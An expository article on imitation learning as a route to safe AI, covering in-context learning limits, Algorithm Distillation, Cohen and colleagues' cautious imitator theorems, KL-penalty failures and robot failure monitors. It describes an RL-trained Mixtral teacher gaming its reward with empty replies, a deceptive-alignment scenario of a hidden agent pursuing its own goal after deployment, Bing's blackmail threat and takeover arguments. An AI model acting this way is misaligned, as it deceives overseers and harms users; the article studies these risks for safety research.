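In the other thought experiment, developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training text, then put several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, and the model would have to work through that chain of ideas again for every token it writes. A student would need weeks or months to learn the material, but could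 then understand the same sentence at a glance. Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes described it.

### Notes and context as substitutes for new weights

The most common reply is that models can write down their reasoning. Within a transformer, information moves only upward through the layers, so a model with 100 layers can do at most about 100 dependent steps before it writes a token. That token then becomes input to the first layer. After 10,000 tokens, the chain of computation can be a million layers long.

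Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, proved that writing down intermediate estimates helps in a very simple case. The model sees examples of inputs and outputs and has to work out the weights of the linear formula that connects them. Without intermediate steps, a one-layer transformer can do no better than a single step of gradient descent, which leaves a large error. If it can write down intermediate estimates, it takes one more step with each estimate and comes very close to the true weights. If each step halved the error, for example, ten steps would reduce it to about 0.1% of its original size. Huang and colleagues also proved that gradient training finds this solution, given examples that include the correct intermediate estimates.

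A similar result holds for temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward will follow each situation. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer can perform one temporal-difference update with each reasoning step it writes. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a minimum that depends on how much experience the prompt contains, and further reasoning alone cannot lower that minimum. The proof covers evaluating a fixed policy, which is easier than improving one.

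In both proofs, each step the model writes contains the complete list of weights it is learning, as exact numbers. A language model writes tokens instead, and with a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries at most about 17 bits. Writing out 30 million 16-bit weights would take about 29 million tokens per update, so a language model cannot copy AlphaZero's learning literally. It would need notes far shorter than the weights but with nearly the same effect on its behavior.

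Those who expect this to work point out that a model could write a good explanation of a matrix once it had understood the idea, and then use that explanation when processing later tokens. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that its own early layers can use easily, to try several, and to detect when one has not helped. Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's notes only add more text of the same kind.

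That answer seems too strong in general. Notes work well when a short result can replace a long calculation. In the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues, for example, a model needs only the latest total from earlier steps. Nobody knows whether a model can compress its understanding of a new field in the same way, and even some defenders of the answer think current models are bad at it.

A related reply is that text in the prompt already acts like a change of weights. Suppose one weight in a network is 2, and the number it multiplies is 1 without the prompt and 1.5 with it. The result with the prompt is 3, the same as if the prompt were missing and the weight were 3. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a general version of this for transformers. They showed that the context changes a layer's output in the same way as adding a rank-one matrix, built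 from two lists of numbers, to the layer's weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the analysis and again found rank-one updates, but left models trained on language for later work.

This shows that a model with fixed weights can behave as if its weights had changed. But the equivalent change differs for each token. If the number for another token rises only from 1 to 1.2, the equivalent weight is 2.4 instead of 3. The equivalence also holds for any text, even in an untrained network, so it is not evidence that the model has learned anything useful. The change also disappears once the text is no longer in the prompt.

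### Algorithm Distillation

Some researchers have trained imitators on records of learning itself. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, did so as follows:

1. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved every action and reward, from the first clumsy attempts to success.
2. They trained a transformer to predict each action from the part of the record before it. Its context was long enough to cover several attempts.
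3. They froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks, with its own actions and their results filling the context.

The imitator here is trained by behavioral cloning, with a learner as the demonstrator. In Dark Room, one of the test tasks, an agent walks around a 9-by-9 grid and earns a reward on one square that it cannot see. Each attempt lasts 20 steps. The imitator improved from one attempt to the next on new goals, while a second imitator, trained only on runs by an expert, mostly failed to explore. In a harder version, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The training records covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions, but the imitator's performance was nearly optimal. It needed a context of two to four attempts to learn well.

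The imitator also learned in fewer steps than its demonstrator, although the demonstrator reached a slightly higher final level. The faster learning is useful, but it makes the copy less faithful. The speedup came partly from how Laskin and colleagues prepared the records. In one experiment they kept only every tenth attempt, so the imitator was copying a learner that seemed to improve ten times as fast.

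*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a blog post, argues that these tasks are too easy to show that the transformer learned a general method of learning. In Dark Room, a simple rule is enough: go back to the square where an earlier attempt ended with a reward, or wander if none did. The rule also explains why the imitator of the expert failed, since every run in its training data ended with a reward and it had no chance to learn what to do without one.

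A test with slot machines fits this explanation less well. During training, the odd-numbered arms paid out most of the time, while in the test the even-numbered ones did. The imitator still did almost as well as the algorithm it had copied, so it must have been using the rewards rather than remembering which arms usually pay. But for ten arms, an algorithm of this kind has to remember only a count and an average for each, or 20 numbers, compared with AlphaZero's 30 million weights.

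Longer histories also strain a transformer's context. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) keeps the latest steps in full and compresses older ones into a memory of fixed size. The method was tested on a slot machine task with a long interruption halfway through. An ordinary imitator with an equally short context forgot the first half and had to explore again. The imitator with compressed memory continued where it left off, even when the interruption was four times as long as in training.

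Ma and colleagues also work out what a perfect imitator of this kind would do. With x for the history so far and M for the task,

P(action | x) = Σ (over all tasks M) P(M | x) · P(action | x, M)

The imitator infers which task it faces and acts as the demonstrator would in that task. However, the paper defines the demonstrator as choosing its actions from the history alone. If x is the full history, the last factor is therefore the same for every task, and the formula only means that the imitator does what the demonstrator would do next. Inferring the task matters when the context is missing part of the history. An imitator can then do well by recognizing a familiar kind of task, without reproducing how the demonstrator learns. The formula also applies only to histories that could occur in the training data, so it guarantees nothing about stages of learning that the data doesn't reach.

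Byrnes therefore proposes a stricter test, in which researchers cut off the records well before the demonstrator has finished learning, then check whether the imitator, in the same environment, gets better than anything it saw. Laskin and colleagues instead recorded their demonstrators until the demonstrators had stopped improving. Ma and colleagues' demonstrator learned the key-and-door task poorly, and they report that this limited their imitator too. In an informal experiment posted in reply to Byrnes, a small network trained on the first 50 pulls of an algorithm playing slot machines went on learning up to the 100th. This is the kind of evidence Byrnes's test calls for, but it comes from a learner with a tiny memory.

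Extending the method to larger problems has been difficult. According to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), collecting enough records can take thousands of training runs, and the ability to learn from context can fade as training continues. One shortcut is to add noise to a finished policy's actions, which produces artificial records of improvement. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that imitators of such records did poorly in unfamiliar environments when the task had safety limits. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) calls the choice of histories the critical design decision. It cites evidence that the training data can determine whether a model memorizes, identifies which known system it is facing, or really learns from context.

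The largest recent system copies the result of learning rather than the process. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) report in *Vintix II* that an earlier attempt to apply Algorithm Distillation to many kinds of task had limited success on new ones. They instead trained a model with 928 million parameters to predict what an already trained demonstrator would do, given a sample of experience from the task. The training set contained 209 tasks, including robot control, driving and heating.

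On 46 new tasks from the same ten areas, the model reached 78% to 102% of the demonstrator's score in four areas when the prompt contained demonstrations. Without demonstrations, it did about as well as with them in eight areas but worse in the other two, which both involve handling objects. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the model's ability to explore is still limited. The model also cannot perform tasks from an entirely new area, because each type of input and output needs its own trained components.

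### Copying the learning rule

Cole Wyeth, whose plan for safe AI depends on close imitation of people, mostly agrees that context alone is not enough, but blames current algorithms rather than imitation itself. People learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. Wyeth now leans toward thinking that modest additions, such as fine-tuning a model from time to time on its own reasoning, would be enough for continual learning.

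Byrnes responds that a system that keeps improving needs some rule for changing its weights while it runs. If that rule is reinforcement learning or self-distillation, the system may regain the ability to improve, but it is no longer a pure imitator, because its later behavior depends on the rule as well as on the demonstrator. His example is a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who were always kind to the ghosts. Without an added rule, the player stays kind but never gets any better, and if it goes on learning from the game's score, it will soon stop being kind.

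Wyeth proposes using imitation to learn the person's learning rule. During training, an outer process would compare the imitator with the person and adjust how the imitator updates its weights. When the imitator later ran alone, it would keep updating its weights by the copied rule, without pursuing a separate goal. Byrnes agrees that this could work in principle if developers had a family of learning algorithms that included the person's and used imitation to find it.

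Byrnes and Wyeth disagree about whether an imitator could feasibly copy someone who is learning. Byrnes argues that the only way to find out where a learning algorithm leads after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps, and that trying out many such algorithms would be impractical. Byrnes estimates that even ambitious searches for new learning algorithms have covered only about 100 bits of choices, a tiny part of the information in a learning algorithm's code. Wyeth accepts that developers would already need a very good continual learning algorithm to start from, but sees no reason in principle why imitation could not then shape it. Wyeth also thinks that a future imitator could reach a chess rating of 3500 if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

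Wyeth's proposal escapes the dilemma in principle. A system counts as an imitator if its runs are close enough to the demonstrator's, and it can meet that standard while its weights change. A bigger problem is that there is little data to learn the rule from. Each person provides only one record of any given year, and nobody can rerun the year to see how differently it might have gone. Small errors in the copied rule could also compound. Wyeth points out that over a very long time it becomes unclear what a correct copy would be, since no person has lived for 1,000 years.

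A more modest option is to keep recording the person and retraining the copy. The copy then follows the person's learning with a delay, but it stops developing when the person leaves.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Byrnes also argued that language models are good at using concepts from their training text but bad at inventing new ones, and added that mathematicians seemed to agree. In one thought experiment, a data center full of language models runs for the equivalent of 100 years without outside contact. Byrnes expected that longer contexts alone would not let the models create new fields of science the way human geniuses would.

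A later result makes this view harder to defend. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they did about 100 years of single-agent work in parallel.

Proving a famous conjecture does not always require a new concept. In the Navier–Stokes case, the origin of the main idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

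The Navier–Stokes proof, like METR's time horizons, does not test pure imitation, because the models were also trained with reinforcement learning. But it is relevant to Byrnes's broader claim that no form of training can teach a model with fixed weights to learn continually. If the agents' weights stayed fixed during those 88 hours, the agents got much further using notes and context than that claim would suggest. Testing imitation itself would require a model trained only to predict what people wrote, and a subject that its training text did not cover.

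## What can be guaranteed, and at what price

The guarantees for behavioral cloning and DAgger assume that the task can be restarted. They don't cover imitating a sales representative who emails clients, because one bad message can permanently end a relationship. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed for a single unending run suits such cases, because it can defer to the demonstrator at any step.

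### An imitator that acts only where its models agree

The imitator starts with a list of models, each a policy that the demonstrator might be following. Every model has a prior weight, which is the probability the imitator gives it at the start, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
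2. It goes down the list from the most probable model and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The developer chooses α, a small positive number.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

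Suppose two models of a driver remain as a car approaches an obstacle. One assigns 70% probability to passing on the left and 30% to passing on the right, while the other assigns 40% and 60%. The imitator goes left with probability 40%, goes right with probability 30%, and lets the driver decide with probability 30%. The first step also prevents self-delusion, since the imitator never treats its own actions as evidence about the demonstrator.

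If the true demonstrator is among the kept models, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator may also pick that action when asked. With p(a) for the demonstrator's probability of action a, the total probability that a happens is therefore

P(a) ≤ p(a) + θ · p(a) = (1 + θ) · p(a)

An action that the demonstrator would never take stays impossible, and other actions become more probable only when the imitator is unsure.

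### The theorems

Write w for the prior weight of the true demonstrator and A for the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator stays among the kept models at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove a limit on how often the imitator asks for help:

expected value of Σ (over all steps) θ³ ≤ S, where S = A · (24/w + 12) / α³

Since the sum is finite even over an endless run, queries must become rare, but they need not stop. If θ fell as 1/√t, where t is the step number, the sum of its cubes would be only about 2.6, but the imitator would still make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps. In general, the theorem limits the expected number of queries in the first t steps to S^(1/3) · t^(2/3).

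The KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator has nearly the same limit. Each step can raise the logarithm of a run's probability by at most log(1 + θ), which is never more than θ. Adding up the steps gives

KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator) over t steps ≤ about S^(1/3) · t^(2/3)

The exact theorem adds small corrections for the chance that the true demonstrator drops out of the kept models. The average divergence per step falls to zero, but the bound on total divergence over the whole run keeps growing, so the theorem does not guarantee that very long runs stay similar.

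The last theorem concerns bad events. If an event has probability p under the demonstrator during the first t steps, the chance that it happens under the imitator while the true demonstrator remains among the kept models is at most roughly

t² · S / [ log( t² · S / (27p) ) ]³

This goes to zero as p does, but very slowly, because p appears only inside a logarithm. The theorems about divergence and bad events also assume that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. A client who is friendlier to the human than to the program would break this assumption.

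### Half a million travel agents

Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and choice, the probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 possible agents. A client leaves when the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other taste as under the client's own, so a client who always wants a star leaves after one restaurant without one.

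Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Clients make requests in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator handled roughly 96% of the requests alone. It remained cautious for a long time. After 1,000 steps of one run, the most probable model gave one combination of choices a 22% chance for the second client, and the other models the imitator had kept ranged from 11% to 44%. The imitator used the lowest of these estimates, 11%.

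The proved limits for the same setting are far too weak to explain why the imitator did so well. With 17 possible actions, α = 10^(−14) and equal prior weights, S is about 2 × 10^50. The cubes of 32,768 probabilities cannot add up to more than 32,768, so the theorem gives no information about a run of this length. The limit on bad events falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^(−2.7 × 10^19). The factor of 1 + θ per step gives a better limit, but since θ can be as large as 1, that limit helps only with events rarer than 2^(−32,768), or about 10^(−9,864).

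### Choosing α and the list of models

A large α makes the imitator ask less often but increases the chance that it discards the true demonstrator. Setting α to 1% of w keeps that chance below 1%. S then grows in proportion to 1/w⁴ and would still be about 3 × 10^31 in the travel agent example. The developer also has to estimate w without knowing which model is true, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for this.

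Their theorems require realizability, which they acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. They think the imitator would plausibly avoid a bad event if the best approximation on the list avoids it, but they have not proved it. The losses that Rohatgi and colleagues found under misspecification are a reason for caution.

A long enough list would make realizability more likely. It could contain every program whose running time grows at most in proportion to the length of its input, with each program's weight halving for every additional bit of length. Some of these programs learn, so in principle the demonstrator could keep learning too. The imitator would be computable, but it would have to compare an astronomical number of programs. The guarantee would be even weaker, because a program of 1,000 bits, about as long as one sentence, has a weight of about 10^(−301), which makes S larger than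 10^1,200. A program that describes a person would be far longer, so S would be larger still.

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post about the result, objected that some of this questioning is unavoidable. The commenter's example has N equally probable models and N decisions. At each decision, all the models but one agree. The dissenting model is usually wrong, but at one unknown decision it is the only correct one, and following the others would be catastrophic. A safe learner has to ask every time, so the number of questions grows as 1/w.

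In reply, a coauthor of the paper agreed about the worst case but considered the example unrealistic, at least early in a run. A single real observation, such as a paragraph of text, typically rules out a large share of the models, so the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Models that behave well until a mistake would do the most damage are harder to rule out this way. Another commenter sketched a method for deterministic demonstrators that needs about log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, where ε is the total prior weight of harmful models and δ is a lower limit on the weight of the true one. Nobody in the discussion knew how large ε/δ is for a realistic list, and one participant thought it could well be 2^100 or more.

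### Why a KL penalty toward an imitator can fail

When developers train a policy with rewards, they often subtract a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence from that policy to an imitator. If the reward is flawed, the penalty is supposed to stop the policy from earning it in ways that no human would. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this may not work for a very capable system.

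A penalty based on the divergence from the new policy to the human demonstrators would give real protection, because that divergence is infinite if the policy ever does something the demonstrators never do. But the developer has only the imitator, which approximates them. Suppose the demonstrators would never take a certain action in some unfamiliar situation, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000 because it has no data on that situation. For a policy that always takes the action there, the divergence is infinite when measured against the demonstrators but only about 10 nats when measured against the imitator.

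An imitator that reasons well about its own uncertainty has to leave many such actions possible. The paper's main theorem shows this for an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the recorded human behavior.
2. Write a second program that acts identically until some event happens for the first time, and from then on follows a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward.
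3. The second program is longer by Δ bits. The extra code has to recognize the event, define the reward and search for the plan.
4. Before the event, both programs make the same predictions, so no recording can favor the first. The second program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's weight.
5. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking plan a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ). A policy that follows the plan has a divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator.

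If Δ is 100 bits, the divergence is about 69 nats, however long the policy runs. Over a million tokens, that is 0.00007 nats per token, so a developer who looks at the average might not notice the divergence.

More recordings help very little. As they accumulate, they cover more events, so the simplest event yet to happen takes more code to describe. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the length of that code grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

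Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance would make matters worse. A policy that must stay within a distance of 0.01 of the imitator would use the full 0.01 to make the highest-reward actions more likely, even if the imitator copied its demonstrators perfectly.

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model from 2023. One copy played a student, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a separate program rated it. The total KL divergence from the original model had to stay below 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

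With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student's replies were then usually empty too, and an empty student reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Empty replies also left room for more turns, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, after which the original model also predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher gave empty replies less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat version in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat version in 85%.

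Adopting a pattern that occurs in about 1 in 22,000 of the imitator's conversations should produce a divergence of about 10 nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 human teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher diverged more from people than from the imitator of people. In longer conversations with the same total divergence allowance, the share of silent turns stayed the same or rose, even though the divergence per token fell.

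The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch to a simple, inhuman pattern while adding little divergence. It did not test whether plans that nearly maximize reward are generally simple, or whether they are dangerous. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

The paper proposes measuring the policy's divergence to the cautious imitator from the never-ending run instead. As long as the kept models still include the true demonstrator, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The policy's divergence from the demonstrator is therefore no larger than the measured divergence, and limiting the measured divergence limits both. The policy would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and it could not go far beyond what the demonstrator might do. Nobody knew how to build a practical version for a large language model. An ensemble of models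 might be a start, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

### Could a pure imitator cause human extinction?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that a system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction:

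1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans with such control would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor copy of a human, and easy to recognize as one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably copy humans well.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because people may have failed to gain total control only because they lacked the means. If so, history gives little evidence of what someone with the means would do. An imitator that runs much faster than a person, or in many copies at once, might have options that nobody has had before. The second premise does not depend on ability, but it also concerns a situation that no human has been in.

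The argument also depends on how one measures a good copy. If the total variation distance between an imitator's runs and a person's is 0.001, a judge who sees a single run can correctly identify which of the two produced it at most 50.05% of the time. Yet the imitator could still cause a catastrophe in one run out of 1,000. Cohen and Hutter's argument makes it likely that disasters would not be typical behavior, but ruling out rare disasters requires a guarantee such as the theorem on unlikely events.

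Most of the paper answers arguments that prediction could produce a hidden agent with its own goals. The best known is deceptive alignment, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In this scenario, part of the network has a long-term goal and knows that training would change it if it predicted badly, so it imitates people well during training and pursues its own goal after deployment.

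Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, such an agent would need beliefs about a world that persists after the current prediction, and the training task doesn't require those beliefs. Second, the agent would not improve accuracy. Another part of the network would have to compute what a human would do, and the agent would only approve the result. A constant "yes" could replace it, so training should gradually repurpose the agent's weights for something more useful. Cohen and Hutter call the second reply less than conclusive because it depends on the network's design.

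The second reply may have a gap. If part of a network affects the output only in situations missing from the training data, the prediction loss does not directly change it, as with the weight w₂ in the steering example. Training might therefore fail to remove a hidden agent, though this does not make one likely to arise.

Another argument is that predicting a person who makes plans requires an ability to plan, and that this ability could take over. Cohen and Hutter answer that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. A network might work out which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured, but nothing happens unless someone connects that internal result to an email account. They also consider whether an imitator might mistake skilled human behavior for perfectly optimal behavior, since "do this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "do this as a human would".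 They answer that even very careful human work looks nothing like a plan that begins with seizing control of the world, so an advanced learner could easily tell the two apart.

A language model might also continue a story in which an AI conquers the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author could describe such a conquest but could not write the instructions for one, so a faithful copy of the author could not either. This argument is convincing for plans that no human could devise, but less so for smaller crimes that a human character could plausibly carry out, such as the blackmail that Bing threatened.

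The argument covers only pure imitators, so it does not apply to leading language models, which also learn from rewards. Cohen and Hutter think systems that plan over the long term and learn from rewards pose a serious extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat those systems differently from pure imitators.

### What clean test runs can prove

A developer who cannot rely on a theorem can run the imitator many times and count the failures. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that would still produce n clean runs at least 5% of the time is the solution of

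(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. After 1,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.3%. If the true rate is that high, the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 runs is

1 − 0.997^100 ≈ 0.26

An imitator that has passed 1,000 tests without a failure could still have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in its next 100 runs.

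| Clean test runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a failure in the next 100 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% |

The first row applies to the travel agent. Even if it loses no client in twenty runs, its true failure rate could still be nearly one in seven. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

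The true failure rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero. But failures can also be more common in real use than the table shows, because successive runs may not be independent. If a robot's gripper wears out, or a language model carries its notes from one task to the next, a problem in one run makes failure in later runs more likely. A thousand tests that each start from a clean state cannot detect such problems.

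### Testing robots in new surroundings

Researchers often test real robots fewer than 50 times per experiment, and usually some of those runs fail. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) provides a method for such small samples. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method calculates a lower limit on the success rate that is as high as that level allows. A second version, for tasks with a continuous score, bounds the whole distribution of scores, so users can see the risk of very bad runs even when the average is good.

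The researchers applied the method to a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. They then added other objects. When one of these was red, the robot succeeded in only 4 of 50 attempts, often because it failed to grasp the cup. When none were red, it succeeded in 38 of 50. The 95% lower limits on its success rate were 3.5% and 64.1%, so someone who needs a 60% success rate could use the robot in the second setting but not the first.

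The method requires no knowledge of the policy or the physics, but it assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same throughout. Even changing light at sunset can break these assumptions. Vincent and colleagues advise fixing the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the limit invalid.

A limit also holds only for the environment where the policy was tested. When the researchers changed the colors of objects or backgrounds in five simulated tasks, performance fell sharply in two and hardly changed in the other three, with no obvious reason why. They conclude that the only way to evaluate a policy under new conditions is to test it there, unless one knows something about how those conditions differ.

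### Detecting failures as they happen

A monitor that warns of trouble during a run could reduce the need to foresee every new condition. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built one that learns only from successful runs, since people can hardly collect examples of every way a robot might fail. It works in two stages:

1. A network learns what the robot's camera images and joint positions look like during successful demonstrations. It then gives each new observation a score that rises as the observation becomes less familiar.
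2. The researchers record these scores in a separate set of successful rollouts and use them to set a threshold for each moment of the task. If the score rises above the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The second stage uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that does not assume the scores follow any particular distribution. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its score stays below the threshold from start to finish with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This limits the rate of false alarms but not of missed failures, because a robot can fail while everything it observes looks familiar.

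The researchers tested several scores and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. Guessing would give 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Alarms often came at a sensible moment, such as when an object slipped out of the gripper.

Even with a valid limit on the false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 0.3% of runs and the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of successful ones. In 1,000 runs, a person would respond to about 50 false alarms and at most three real ones. Raising the alarm threshold would save time, but more failures would go undetected.

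New conditions caused more trouble on the real robots than in simulation. One robot had learned to fold a red towel, and the researchers gave it a crumpled one with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. Another had learned to wipe up spills with white and gray towels, and they gave it a green one. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, most versions of the monitor performed worse, and some raised an alarm in nearly every run, including successful ones. Some of those successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some justification. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs before relying on the monitor there.
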